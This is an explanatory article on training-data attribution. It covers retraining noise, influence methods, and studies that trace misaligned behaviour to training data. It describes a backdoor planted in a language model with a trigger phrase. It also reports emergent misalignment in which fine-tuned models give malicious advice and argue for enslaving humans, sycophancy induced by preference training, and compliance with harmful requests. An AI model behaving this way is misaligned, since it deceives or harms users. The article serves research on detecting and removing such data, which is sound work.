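| Leave-out effect | any | remove the example | retrain |

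### Exact rankings that disagree

To separate the two causes, Li and colleagues trained the simple image classifier from the first section, a logistic regression, on 20,000 small pictures of clothing from the FashionMNIST dataset. They then changed one part of the specification at a time and ranked 1,000 training pictures by their effect on each query.

They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

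| Part changed | Comparison | τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | loss and smoothed margin | 1.000 | 100% |
| Score | loss and hard margin | 0.747 | 87% |
| Score | loss and logit | 0.408 | 70% |
| Change to the data | removal and a tiny added weight | 0.980 | 99% |
| Change to the data | removal and 10,000 times that added weight | 0.771 | 89% |
| Training process | one step and five steps | 0.957 | 98% |
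| Training process | one step and re-optimisation | 0.043 | 52% |

A *logit* is the model's raw output for one label, and the hard margin is the margin from the datamodel experiments. A training picture can raise the correct logit while raising a wrong one even more, so it can look helpful by the correct logit and harmful by the hard margin. The smoothed margin always rises when the loss falls, so the two give the same ranking.

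The disagreement is largest in the last row. The effect of a single step depends on the size of an example's gradient. The effect of re-optimisation also depends on the curvature of the loss, which determines how far the weights move before the other examples' gradients offset that example's gradient.

When Li and colleagues kept the specification fixed and compared quick estimates with exact results, the rankings agreed less as the change to the model grew. Better approximations can reduce this ordinary inaccuracy, but they cannot make the rankings in the table agree.

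A follow-up test with a small neural network on CIFAR-10 found τ close to zero between removing an example and giving it more weight. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two measures disagreed about whether an example raised or lowered the score around 90% of the time, far more often than expected by chance. That is possibly because re-optimising the network moved its score in the same direction after either change.

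### The behaviour score in a language model

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 school science questions. They planted a *backdoor*, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when a trigger appears. In 500 examples, the prompt contained both a particular context and a trigger phrase, and the response gave a correct explanation followed by the wrong answer. Another 500 had the trigger phrase in a harmless context and kept the right answer. The fine-tuned model gave the planted wrong answer to 81% of new questions that had both the context and the trigger phrase, and it answered about 94% of ordinary questions correctly.

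TracIn then ranked the training examples four times, each time using a different behaviour score. The table gives the AUPRC, which measures how well a ranking puts the planted examples at the top. A perfect ranking gets 1 and a random one about 0.1, since a tenth of the examples were planted. For each ranking, Li and colleagues removed the top 10% of examples and retrained the model.

| Behaviour score | AUPRC | Planted examples removed | Backdoor success after retraining |
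|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on the explanation | 0.10 | 11% | 80% |
| Loss on the whole response | 0.48 | 50% | 56% |
| Margin of the answer | 0.78 | 75% | 5% |
| Logit of the answer | 0.87 | 84% | 5% |

The explanation loss doesn't help here because the planted examples had normal explanations. The response loss averages over every word, so the one wrong letter at the end has little effect on it. Response loss results also varied a lot between the three training seeds (the numbers that set the random choices in training). Answer logit also beat response loss on two other models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, though it reached only 0.46 on Llama.

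The behaviour measured depends on both the prompt and the output scored. Scoring the logit of the *correct* answer, with the trigger still in the prompt, reduced TracIn's AUPRC from 0.87 to 0.06, which is worse than random. The planted examples make the correct answer less likely, so TracIn put them at the bottom of its ranking.

In a second task, some training examples had wrong answers and others had explanations copied from unrelated questions. Scores based on the answer detected the wrong answers with an AUPRC of 0.64 to 0.94, compared with 0.11 to 0.13 for explanation loss. Explanation loss was better at detecting the mismatched explanations. With gradient similarity, for example, it reached 0.60, compared with 0.24 for the answer margin. So the most influential data for a single model depends on whether the score measures influence on its answers or its explanations.

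A well-chosen score still doesn't determine how to divide the credit. Removing 84% of the planted examples worked about as well as removing all of them, so the remaining 80 or so could not sustain the backdoor. But when the examples selected by another method were removed, which included 20% of the planted ones, the backdoor's success rate stayed at 80%. Those 100 planted examples had a joint leave-out effect of almost zero, although they were no different in kind from the other 400. This is the same redundancy problem, and it arises here even though the responsible data is known.

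These tests measure how useful a score is for finding bad data, not how accurately it estimates influence. Which score worked best also depended on the method. In a test with mislabelled CIFAR-10 images, switching from loss to logit raised AUPRC from 0.35 to 0.60 for TracIn but lowered it from 0.54 to 0.42 for LiSSA, an influence-function method. The two methods assume different training processes and both use approximations, so we can't tell from this result whether a method estimated the wrong quantity or estimated the right one poorly.

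### Comparing distributions of models

One result from the backdoor experiment looks like chance. The LESS method, using response loss, selected only 11% of the planted examples, but removing its selection lowered the backdoor's success rate to 62% on average. Removing other selections with just as many planted examples did not change the success rate. The LESS result had a spread of 29 percentage points across three seeds, so the backdoor may have failed to form in one of the runs.

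*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) measured this kind of chance variation in fine-tuning by rerunning the same recipe with different seeds. The variance between training runs was roughly twice the sampling variance that researchers usually report. Comparing one model trained with a source to one trained without it may therefore provide only weak evidence about the source.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* treats each training run as a draw from a distribution of possible models. A source's influence is then the difference between the distribution with the source and the distribution without it. There are several ways to measure that difference:

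- *Mean influence* is the change in the average score. If v(S) is an average over runs, this is the leave-out effect.
- *Variance influence* is the change in how much the score varies between runs.
- *Wasserstein influence* is, roughly, how far the scores in one distribution would have to move to match the other.

Suppose every model trained without source A gives 10% misaligned answers. With A, half the models give none and half give 20%. The average is 10% either way, so A's mean influence is zero. Its Wasserstein influence is 0.10, because turning one distribution of scores into the other requires moving every score by 10 percentage points. A developer who plans to release one model would want to know about A, since it creates an even chance of doubling the rate of misaligned answers.

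In practice, the choice of measure changes which training data ranks as most influential. The paper ranked random subsets of two training sets, one about concrete and one of handwritten digits. The top tenth by mean influence and the top tenth by Wasserstein influence shared about half their members. The top tenths by mean and by variance influence overlapped by 8% on one training set and 11% on the other, about what chance would give.

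*f-INE* (2025) similarly defines influence as how easily one can tell the two distributions apart. Measures of this kind and Wasserstein influence detect effects that an average misses, but they have no sign, so they can't show whether a source made a model better or worse. Another solution is to keep the mean but change the behaviour score. If the score is 1 when a model gives more than 15% misaligned answers and 0 otherwise, A's leave-out effect in the example is 0.5. So the choice between means and distributions is partly another choice of behaviour score.

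### Why removing one example looks like noise

Suppose removing an example changes the average score by d, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of σ. With n runs that include the example and n that don't, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). For d to be twice the standard error, n has to be 8(σ/d)². If d is a tenth of σ, that means 800 runs of each kind.

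This is why the distributional paper describes leave-one-out retraining as "not broken, just noisy". With the concrete data, the correlation between predicted and actual effects of removing single examples was close to zero for individual runs but approached 90% when the researchers averaged over hundreds of seeds.

Noise also lowers the measured accuracy of attribution methods on larger changes. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, studied the linear datamodelling score (LDS), which compares predictions with the results of training on random subsets. If λ is the variance due to chance divided by the variance due to the choice of subset, and R is the number of runs per subset, then

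measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

They estimated λ for three combinations of model and dataset. The formula then gives the correlation that a *perfect* method would appear to have:

| Model and data | λ | 1 run | 5 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 images | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 articles | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| BERT, QNLI question-and-sentence pairs | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

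Park and colleagues tested TRAK with five runs per subset. If the noise was similar, TRAK's LDS of 0.36 on CIFAR-10 would have been about 0.47 without it. Noise therefore explains some of TRAK's shortfall, but probably not most of it.

Vary and colleagues correct for the noise by training at least two models per subset, using the differences between them to estimate the variance due to chance, and subtracting it. This gives the usual five-run LDS just as accurately with two to five times fewer training runs. The method corrects the overall correlation but doesn't reveal the true effect of any particular subset. The random subsets also differ from one another in many examples, whereas removing a single example produces a much smaller signal and a correspondingly larger λ.

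The most thorough direct test on a language model is in *LoRIF* by Li, Le and colleagues (2026), which introduces a more efficient influence-function method of the same name. They trained GPT2-small on 1,024 Wikipedia passages and chose 50 at random to remove one at a time. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on all the passages and 50 models that were each missing a different one of the chosen passages, 2,550 runs in total.

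Within each seed, all 51 models had the same starting weights and saw the data in the same order, so much of the chance variation cancels when they are compared. If the results of paired runs have a correlation of 0.9, for example, a comparison needs only a tenth as many runs as it would without pairing to reach the same precision.

For each of 487 test passages, the researchers ranked the 50 removals by their average effect on the loss and compared this with the ranking from influence estimates. The average rank correlation was 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for an older method, LoGRA. So removing a single example has an effect beyond noise, and influence estimates predict some of it. The correlations are modest, though, and it isn't clear how much of the shortfall comes from remaining noise and how much from inaccurate estimates. The reported confidence intervals, about ±0.012, account for the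 choice of test passages but not for the choice of 50 removed passages or 50 seeds.

### When the model sees the source

The order of training can affect behaviour even when training involves no chance. For example, suppose a model has one weight, which starts at 0. Training on source A moves the weight halfway to 1, and training on source B moves it halfway to 0. The behaviour score is the weight's final value.

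| Order | Final weight | Final weight without A | A's leave-out effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| B, then A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

A's train-alone effect is 0.50 in both cases. Its leave-out effect is smaller when it comes first, because B undoes half of it.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, measure this with *trajectory-specific* leave-one-out effects. They ask what would happen to the final model if one example were missing from the particular step where it appeared, with every other step using the same data. Their estimate is

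η ∇fᵀ [ product of (I − η_k H_k) over all later steps k ] ∇L

where η is the size of the step that used the example, ∇L is the example's gradient at that step, ∇f is the gradient of the final score, and H_k is the curvature of the data in step k. Each later step can shrink the example's effect, and it does so most when its data resembles the example. An early text about quantum computing therefore has less effect on the final model if many similar texts follow it. An ordinary influence function would give an early and a late copy of the text the same score.

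For Pythia-410M, a small language model, the estimated influence of training data was high very briefly at the start, low for most of training, and higher again towards the end. Actual training runs support this pattern. Choosing good data only during the two high-influence periods, which together made up less than half of training, improved the model about as much as choosing it throughout. Choosing good data only in the first 4% of training gave about half of that improvement.

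A source can even change from helpful to harmful during training. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, trained a simple network to list the features of animals and plants. It learned to distinguish animals from plants first, and mammals from birds later. Training on "dog" helped it with "sparrow" during the first stage, because both are animals, and hurt it during the second, because only one is a bird. Retraining without "dog" showed a similar pattern. The researchers also removed examples for short periods only, and the damage was greatest when the example's estimated influence was at its peak.

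In language models, they found that influence changed suddenly at known stages of learning, such as when the model learns to continue repeated patterns of text. The clean reversal from helpful to harmful comes from the simple network, which its designers built to learn in stages, so it is uncertain how often the influence of whole datasets reverses this way in a large model.

### What a specification can settle

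Many of these disagreements disappear once people state what they did. For example, the distributional paper kept the number of training steps the same after removing data. A separate test in the LoRIF paper removed up to a quarter of a larger training set and kept the number of passes through the data the same, so removing data also shortened training. These are different experiments, and both are valid. The same goes for the choice between logit and loss, removal and added weight, or mean and variance. A specification can also fix the order of the data or define v(S) as an average over random orders.

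A precisely defined score may still not measure the behaviour people care about. "The logit of the wrong answer" is a good score for a planted backdoor because the researchers designed the backdoor. A disposition such as misalignment has no single obvious score, and two reasonable scores could attribute it to different training data.

Even after every choice is specified, estimates of the contribution still contain noise and approximation error. More training runs reduce the noise, but for a large pretrained model even a second run may be too expensive. The contribution is then well defined, but its value is unknown.

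A source's effect on an individual model is also uncertain. Suppose a developer trains 100 models with source A, and 60 of them have a harmful habit. When the developer trains with the same 100 seeds but without A, only 20 do. A's leave-out effect is 40 percentage points, but the developer has released one of the 60 and wants to know whether A caused the habit in that model.

The two percentages only narrow the chance that A was necessary for the habit in the released model to between 67% and 100%, however accurately the developer measures them. The 20 seeds that produce the habit without A might all be among the 60 that produce it with A, in which case A made the difference for 40 of the 60. Or the 20 might all be among the other 40, in which case A made the difference for all 60.

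Comparing the runs seed by seed would narrow this down, but "the same seed without A" is ambiguous. When LoRIF removed a passage, it left that passage's batch one passage short. Filling the gap with the next passage would instead have shifted the contents of every later batch. Both versions use the same seed and the same remaining data, but they can produce different models, and the habit might appear in only one of them.

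## What has been found when misaligned behaviour is traced to data?

Emergent misalignment is useful for studying attribution because researchers cause it on purpose and know what the fine-tuning data contained. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned a model to write insecure code and it began to argue for enslaving humans and to give malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or finance has a similar effect. One explanation is that models learn to represent villainous characters, or *personas*, from pretraining text, and that the fine-tuning makes them behave more like those characters.

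Some studies of misaligned behaviour measure train-alone or leave-out effects by retraining models. A single run can supply both, since a model trained on 5% of a dataset is also a model trained without the other 95%. Other studies measure only how closely the training text resembles the behaviour, not the text's effect on it.

### Bad advice

Paulo and colleagues measured both kinds of effect. In their main experiment, they fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. In one example, someone asks about digital marketing courses, and the answer is to avoid formal education and post at random on social media. They used influence functions to rank the examples by their effect on misaligned answers. They then removed some examples and fine-tuned again, with 12 random seeds for each filtered version of the data. To score a model, they asked it 44 questions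 and had another language model judge the answers.

| Training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| All 5,900 examples | about 45% |
| Without a random 20% | about 45% |
| Without the most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Without the least influential 20% | almost 55% |
| A random 5% only | slightly more than with all the examples |

Before fine-tuning, fewer than 5% of the model's answers were misaligned. A random 5% of the data, or 295 examples, therefore has a train-alone effect of at least 40 percentage points. Its leave-out effect must be close to zero, because removing four times as many random examples made almost no difference. In this respect the examples are like duplicates, though they are not copies of each other.

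Training on a random 1% of the examples was not enough to produce the misaligned behaviour. But one pass through 59 examples gives the model only about four updates, so the cause may be too little training as much as too little data. When Paulo and colleagues repeated examples to keep the number of updates constant, the most influential 1% produced most of the effect of the full dataset, and the least influential 1% produced hardly any.

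The examples are largely redundant, but some have more effect than others. Training on one 5% subset gave a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while training on another gave only 20%. When the researchers divided the data into ten equal groups by influence and trained on each separately, the rate tended to rise with the group's influence.

Removing the least influential examples increased misalignment, giving them a leave-out effect of about −10 points. Yet training on low-influence examples alone still produces a misaligned model. The same data therefore increases misalignment when used alone and reduces it when added to the rest. Perhaps these examples are milder, so they dilute the others. Some are merely unhelpful, such as one that recommends a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience.

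Applying the three PID equations directly to these scores creates a problem when the leave-out effect is negative. The leave-out effect equals unique information plus synergy, so at least one of those atoms would have to be negative. This problem arises because adding a source can reduce misalignment, whereas it never reduces mutual information.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) found a more extreme case in *Concept Influence*. They fine-tuned models on four datasets, each half harmless and half harmful, and used a language model to score how "evil" the resulting models were, from 0 to 100. Training on only the 10–20% of examples ranked as most harmful could give a much higher score than training on the full dataset. With insecure code, the full dataset gave a score of about 1, and a selected subset gave a score about ten times higher. Training on that subset alone therefore produced roughly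 1,000% of the full dataset's effect, so this percentage can't be the subset's share of the credit. The harmless examples were suppressing the effect of the harmful ones.

### Do models agree on which examples matter?

Every model that Paulo and colleagues tested became misaligned after training on bad advice, but the examples ranked as most influential differed from model to model. On a dataset of bad advice about cars, the rank correlation between two models' influence scores was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6. On the career and education datasets, some correlations were negative. Noise doesn't explain most of the difference, because scores from different seeds of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85.

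Those figures compare estimates, so the researchers also retrained OLMo after filtering its data with scores from other models. Filtering with most of these scores still changed its behaviour in the expected direction, but the difference in effect between removing the most and the least influential examples was smaller than with OLMo's own scores. The same was true when they retrained a Qwen model and a Llama model. Models from the same family did not clearly agree more than models from different families.

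An example's contribution therefore depends on the starting model as well as the example's text. The claim "this advice causes misalignment" is incomplete without a starting model, and a developer who filters a dataset using one model's scores may leave in much of the data that affects another model.

How harmful an example looks is also an imperfect guide to how much it contributes to misalignment. Paulo and colleagues compared influence functions with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful questions and answers. On a mixture of good and bad advice, WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, and better than the influence scores did. But removing the examples with the highest influence scores lowered misalignment slightly more than removing those chosen by WildGuard, although it removed fewer of the bad ones. An automated judge found that influential examples tended to be overconfident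 and clearly wrong, but choosing data by those properties changed misalignment less than choosing it by influence.

### Text that resembles the behaviour

If fine-tuning strengthens personas that a model already has, the original source may be in the pretraining data. Vetter and colleagues looked for it in four open models. They compared models fine-tuned on harmful advice with models fine-tuned on harmless advice, using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into *features* that people can often interpret.

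Some of the features that differed seem to control the behaviour. The clearest one, in Gemma 3 27B, responds to requests for an "uncensored" or "evil" assistant. Artificially strengthening it in a well-behaved model made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on harmful advice. Random features from the same pool almost never had such an effect. This is good evidence that the features affect behaviour, but it doesn't show which documents produced them.

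To trace the features to text, Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web documents by how strongly each one activated them. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and cynical opinion pieces. Up to this point the method measures only similarity. The models' pretraining data isn't public, so these documents may not have been in it.

The researchers then tested whether the documents could cause misalignment. They selected about 1,000 documents for each of three features, used a language model to write a matching prompt for each document, and fine-tuned on the results. In one version, the answers kept the content and tone of the human-written text. In another, GPT-4o-mini wrote a new question and answer, using the document only as inspiration.

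The human-written version did not reliably cause misalignment. Its highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers about a third of the time. The synthetic version reached 10.4% on the same model, and fewer than 10% of the answers were incoherent. Synthetic pairs based on one Gemma model's features also worked on the other Gemma model.

A document's relevance to a behaviour is therefore weak evidence that it caused the behaviour. These documents described the right sort of character and activated the right features, and training on the raw text strengthened the intended feature in 21 of 23 cases, but the misaligned behaviour did not reliably follow. This result does not rule out the documents as a cause. Fine-tuning an assistant on 1,000 web pages differs from including those pages in pretraining, where a model might learn what a villain is without starting to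 act like one. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that the direct test would be to add or remove such documents during pretraining, which they could not afford.

They also made synthetic pairs from random web documents, which gave 4.0% misaligned answers on Gemma 3. Since the relevant documents gave 10.4%, they conclude that the content contributed the larger share of the effect. That conclusion depends on the order in which one adds the ingredients:

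| Order | Credit to relevant content | Credit to model-written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written answers first | 6.4 points | 4.0 points |
| Relevant content first | 4.6 points | 5.8 points |

These figures are rough, because the human-written version made many answers incoherent and the baseline was not exactly zero. Still, they show the same ambiguity as the invented case with sources A and B. The experiment gives good evidence that content and form both matter, but it doesn't show that either accounts for most of the result.

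Similarity can still help find harmful data. Kowal and colleagues compared influence functions with a *vector filter*, which measures how closely an example's internal representation matches a direction for a trait such as "evil". The filter does not estimate the effect of removing the example, but it ran 20 times faster than influence functions. When the researchers retrained models to test the rankings, the filter did well on opinions and medical advice, where the harmful examples resembled the behaviour they caused. It sometimes failed completely on a dataset of mathematical mistakes, which can also make a model misbehave but do not resemble evil behaviour.

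They also tried the filter on OpenAssistant, a set of human-written conversations. Training on all the English conversations raised a model's evil score from 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% that the filter ranked safest raised it to just 0.8, and the model followed instructions as well as one trained on everything. This is a train-alone effect, and it shows that nearly all of the data was redundant for teaching the model to follow instructions.

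### Preference data

Developers often train a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked accepted and the other rejected. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the accepted answers more likely relative to the rejected ones. Two studies used similar methods to trace bad behaviour to such pairs and got very different results.

In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri studied OLMo 2 7B. After DPO, the model often complied with harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit, although it had refused them before. They represented this change as a direction in the model's internal activity. They also represented each training pair as a direction, using the difference between its accepted and rejected answers, and ranked the pairs by how closely their directions matched that of the change.

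The ranking itself measures only similarity, but they checked it by retraining:

| Change to the 378,000 pairs | Fall in the rate of harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap "accepted" and "rejected" in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove data from the four worst of 20 models that wrote the answers | 84% |

The first and last rows show the effects of leaving data out. These add up to 147%, so they cannot be separate shares of one whole. The flagged pairs and the four models' data probably overlap, and one could treat either as "the source". Swapping the labels differs from leaving data out because the swapped pairs teach the model to refuse.

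This case favoured similarity because the data contained direct examples of the behaviour. In the highest-ranked pairs, the accepted answer complied with an offensive or explicit request and the rejected answer refused.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied a behaviour without finding examples of it in the training data. In their test, a model is *sycophantic* if it answers a factual question correctly and then changes its answer when the user objects. OLMo 3 7B did this 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards. Yet only 11 of about 260,000 training pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those showed sycophantic agreement. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false belief, it was usually the rejected one.

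The researchers tried Goodfire's method anyway, but removing as many as 60,000 of the highest-ranked pairs had little effect. Training on random subsets helps to explain why. One half of the dataset contained 125,000 pairs, and about 75,000 of them were enough to produce the full level of sycophancy. Even if all 60,000 removed pairs came from that half, 65,000 would remain, which is not far below 75,000. A perfect ranking might therefore also fail this test, so the failure isn't good evidence that the ranking was wrong.

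That half consisted of *delta-learning* pairs, in which a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every accepted answer and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected answer. In the other half, GPT-4.1 chose between answers from many models. Blank and colleagues trained on each half separately, which gives a real version of the table for A and B:

| Pairs used in DPO | Sycophantic answers | Rise from 12% |
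|---|---|---|
| Delta-learning pairs only | 35% | 23 points |
| GPT-judged pairs only | under 22% | under 10 points |
| Full dataset | 32% | 20 points |

Leaving aside 10,000 other pairs, the delta-learning half has a train-alone effect of 23 points and a leave-out effect of more than 10. It is clearly the more important half, but its share of the total effect is "115%" by the first measure and "more than half" by the second, and both descriptions are correct. The GPT-judged half has a leave-out effect of about −3 points.

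The cause seems to be the contrast between the two models. Qwen3-32B is 22.5 times as sycophantic as Qwen3-0.6B, and its answers apparently carry some trace of this even on unrelated subjects. Swapping the accepted and rejected labels reduced sycophancy to 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of models, the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. Ordinary fine-tuning on the accepted answers alone increased sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did. The best candidate for the source is therefore the choice of which two models to compare, and it would be misleading to credit the behaviour to the accepted answers or to any particular pair of answers.

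*Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* found a similar problem with ordinary fine-tuning. It tested several attribution methods on habits that an OLMo model shows after assistant training, such as telling people "your feelings are valid". Fewer than 0.2% of the training documents contained both "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern", but removing the 10% of documents that each method ranked highest did not make the phrase less common. For most habits, no method did better than removing documents at random. The same methods worked in a test that mixed emergent-misalignment data with harmless data.

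Training on coding problems alone also brought out most of these habits. Coding problems are an odd source for sympathetic phrases, so it is more likely that the model had already picked up the habits from earlier text and that almost any training as an assistant brings them out. If so, the fine-tuning data has a large train-alone effect, but it triggers habits the model learned elsewhere. Holding earlier training fixed keeps the earlier text's contribution out of v(S), so no analysis of the fine-tuning data could reveal it.

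### A planted behaviour in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own training data. It writes several answers, called *rollouts*, and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a behaviour in this process to see whether attribution methods could find its cause. The behaviour was responding to the nonsense word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT". The known cause was a set of rollouts containing "QZXBT" that received a bonus reward; only some of the rollouts containing the word did. The accompanying test software is called BehaviorTrace.

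Retraining without the rewarded rollouts lowered the share of test prompts that triggered the behaviour by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 on three seeds. Removing the same number of random rollouts did not change that share on any seed. These are leave-out effects, and the contrast with random removal is good evidence that the rewarded rollouts mattered. However, there were only 20 test prompts, so the smallest effect amounts to three prompts. The results also come from an earlier version of the experiment, in which the bonus applied throughout training. In the main version it applied only during the first 200 of 1,000 steps.

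The behaviour also depended on a supervised warm-up. The model had only 1.5 billion parameters and first had to be trained on ten examples of the planted response, because a bonus cannot reinforce a word that the model never writes. On one seed, about 65% of test prompts still triggered the behaviour after the rewarded rollouts were removed, and Nautiyal describes the other 35% as the part that reinforcement learning added. That is correct as a leave-out effect. But without the warm-up, the bonus would probably have produced nothing, so the warm-up's leave-out effect would be close to 100%. The two effects would then add up to about 135%, which can happen when one source depends on another.

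Nautiyal then asked whether gradient-based methods could find the rewarded rollouts without retraining. The table shows the share of each method's top-ranked rollouts that were truly responsible in the main version of the experiment.

| Method | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method that looks for the behaviour | 0.404 | 0.392 | 0.421 |
| Gradient size alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
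| Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |

The targeted methods scored well, but ranking by gradient size (second row) did slightly better on two of the three seeds, even though it uses no information about the behaviour. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares rollouts within a group and learns nothing from a group whose rollouts all get the same reward. The planted bonus made rewards differ, so it also made the gradients larger. The methods mostly detected when the model was learning rather than what taught it the behaviour. Among the training steps where the bonus applied, every method did about as well as chance. This was partly inevitable, because all the rollouts in a step shared a single gradient record.

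Calculating a gradient for each rollout gave inconclusive results. A method succeeded if a rollout with the planted word scored higher than one without it from the same group, which would happen half the time by chance. After a correction for each rollout's fluency, one method succeeded 62% of the time on rollouts from one trained model. On a fresh set of rollouts from the same model, it succeeded 53% of the time, which was not clearly better than chance. Someone who had run only the first test could have concluded that the method worked.

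The experiment shows that the rewarded rollouts can have a clear joint effect even when these methods cannot reliably identify them. It covers only one small model, one algorithm and one artificial behaviour, so it does not show that attribution is impossible in reinforcement learning.

### Removing data before pretraining

Pretraining experiments can measure the effect of documents at the stage where a model would normally encounter them. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch with and without text related to biological weapons. Their stronger filter removed the pretraining documents that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the total, and they substituted other text to keep the amount of training the same.

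This measures the leave-out effect of a whole topic. On one of two tests of the relevant knowledge, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their general abilities did not obviously decline. Further training on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text did not fully restore the knowledge. The rest of the pretraining data evidently could not replace what was removed.

Filtering probably worked here because specialised facts tend to appear alongside specialised words. A list of terms can therefore remove most of the documents that teach a fact, including those that duplicate one another. A disposition such as sycophancy may have no vocabulary of its own to filter by. The result also concerns knowledge, not willingness to cause harm. The filtered models could still answer the questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer, so their ability to use dangerous information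 came from elsewhere in the data.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding documents containing deliberately false information about the same topic. Training on these often *raised* the filtered models' scores, so here too a document's content was a poor guide to its effect. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models better at guessing answers to biology questions.

Tice and colleagues come closest to testing Anthropic's claim that stories about evil AI make models misaligned. Besides filtering out discussion of AI, they added synthetic documents in which AIs behaved well or badly. These documents made up about 1% of the training data. Of the two sets of questions they used, only the first covered situations like those in the added documents.

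| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, first set | Misaligned choices, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Each comparison with ordinary web text gives a leave-out effect, since training without the added documents produces the ordinary model. The fall of 14 to 18 points after filtering supports the idea behind Anthropic's claim, at least for small models that choose between two written options. It does not isolate the effect of stories about evil AI, because the filter removed most discussion of AI, including neutral and favourable text.

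The documents about misaligned AIs give weaker support. They raised misalignment by 6 points on the first set and not at all on the second. After the same post-training, the model trained on them was less misaligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in later training. If so, the same documents contribute to misalignment in the pretrained model and help to prevent it in the finished one. The documents about aligned AIs had a more lasting effect. After post-training, the model trained on them chose the misaligned option 9% of the time when prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

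The effect of ordinary AI discussion also depends on the rest of the training data. Removing the discussion made a large difference by itself, but little difference once the data included the documents about aligned AIs, perhaps because there was little misalignment left to remove. Whatever the reason, the 14 points measure the effect of AI discussion in one training set and would not carry over to another.

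Each of these models was pretrained only once, because repeating the runs was too expensive. The reported errors account for variation between prompt wordings but not between training runs. The fall from 45% to 9% is probably too large to be due to chance. The rise from 45% to 51% is much less certain, and training with another seed could plausibly shrink or reverse it.

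## When is a source's contribution well defined?

Most measures of a source's contribution give the same answer when the effects of the sources add up:

v(A and B) = v(A) + v(B)

If v(A and B) = v(A) + v(B), then A's leave-out effect, v(A and B) − v(B), equals its train-alone effect, v(A). With two sources, every semivalue, including the Shapley value, is a weighted average of these two effects, so it also equals v(A). A's coefficient in a linear datamodel equals v(A) too, whatever the inclusion rate. With more than two sources, these measures all give the same value for A if A adds the same amount to every set of other sources.

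Influence estimates can still differ from a source's actual contribution. Suppose source A trains one weight and source B trains another, each with nine observations and the same penalty as in the ridge regression example, and the behaviour score is the sum of the two weights. Each source adds 0.90 to the score, whether or not the other is present. The influence estimate is only 0.09 for each, because it extrapolates from a tiny change in how much the source counts in training to removing the source completely.

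Unique information can also remain undetermined when effects add up. The net overlap R − S is then zero, so redundancy and synergy are equal, but they need not be zero. In the two-bit copy, for example, Ann's and Bob's train-alone effects, leave-out effects and Shapley values are all one bit, yet the unique information of each can be anything from zero to one bit.

### When the range closes

If no atom is negative, R is at least the net overlap (or zero, if the net overlap is negative) and at most the smaller train-alone effect. The range of possible values therefore has a width of

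min( v(A), v(B) ) − max( 0, v(A) + v(B) − v(A and B) )

Since U_A is v(A) − R, its range has the same width as R's. Van Santen and colleagues show that this width is always the smallest of the two train-alone effects and the two leave-out effects. In the running example these four effects are 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, so the width is 0.10.

The range closes to a single value only if one of the four effects is zero. Taking B as the source with the zero, there are two possibilities:

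- B gives nothing by itself. R is then zero, U_A is v(A), and anything extra that the pair produces is synergy.
- B adds nothing to A. S is then zero, R is v(B), and U_A is v(A) − v(B).

In the reinforcement learning experiment with the planted behaviour, the bonus reward is probably a real example of a source that has no effect by itself. On one seed, the supervised warm-up alone triggered the behaviour on about 65% of test prompts, and the bonus added the other 35%. If the bonus would have done nothing without the warm-up, then under any choice of measure the warm-up has 65 points of unique contribution, the bonus has none, and the remaining 35 points are synergy.

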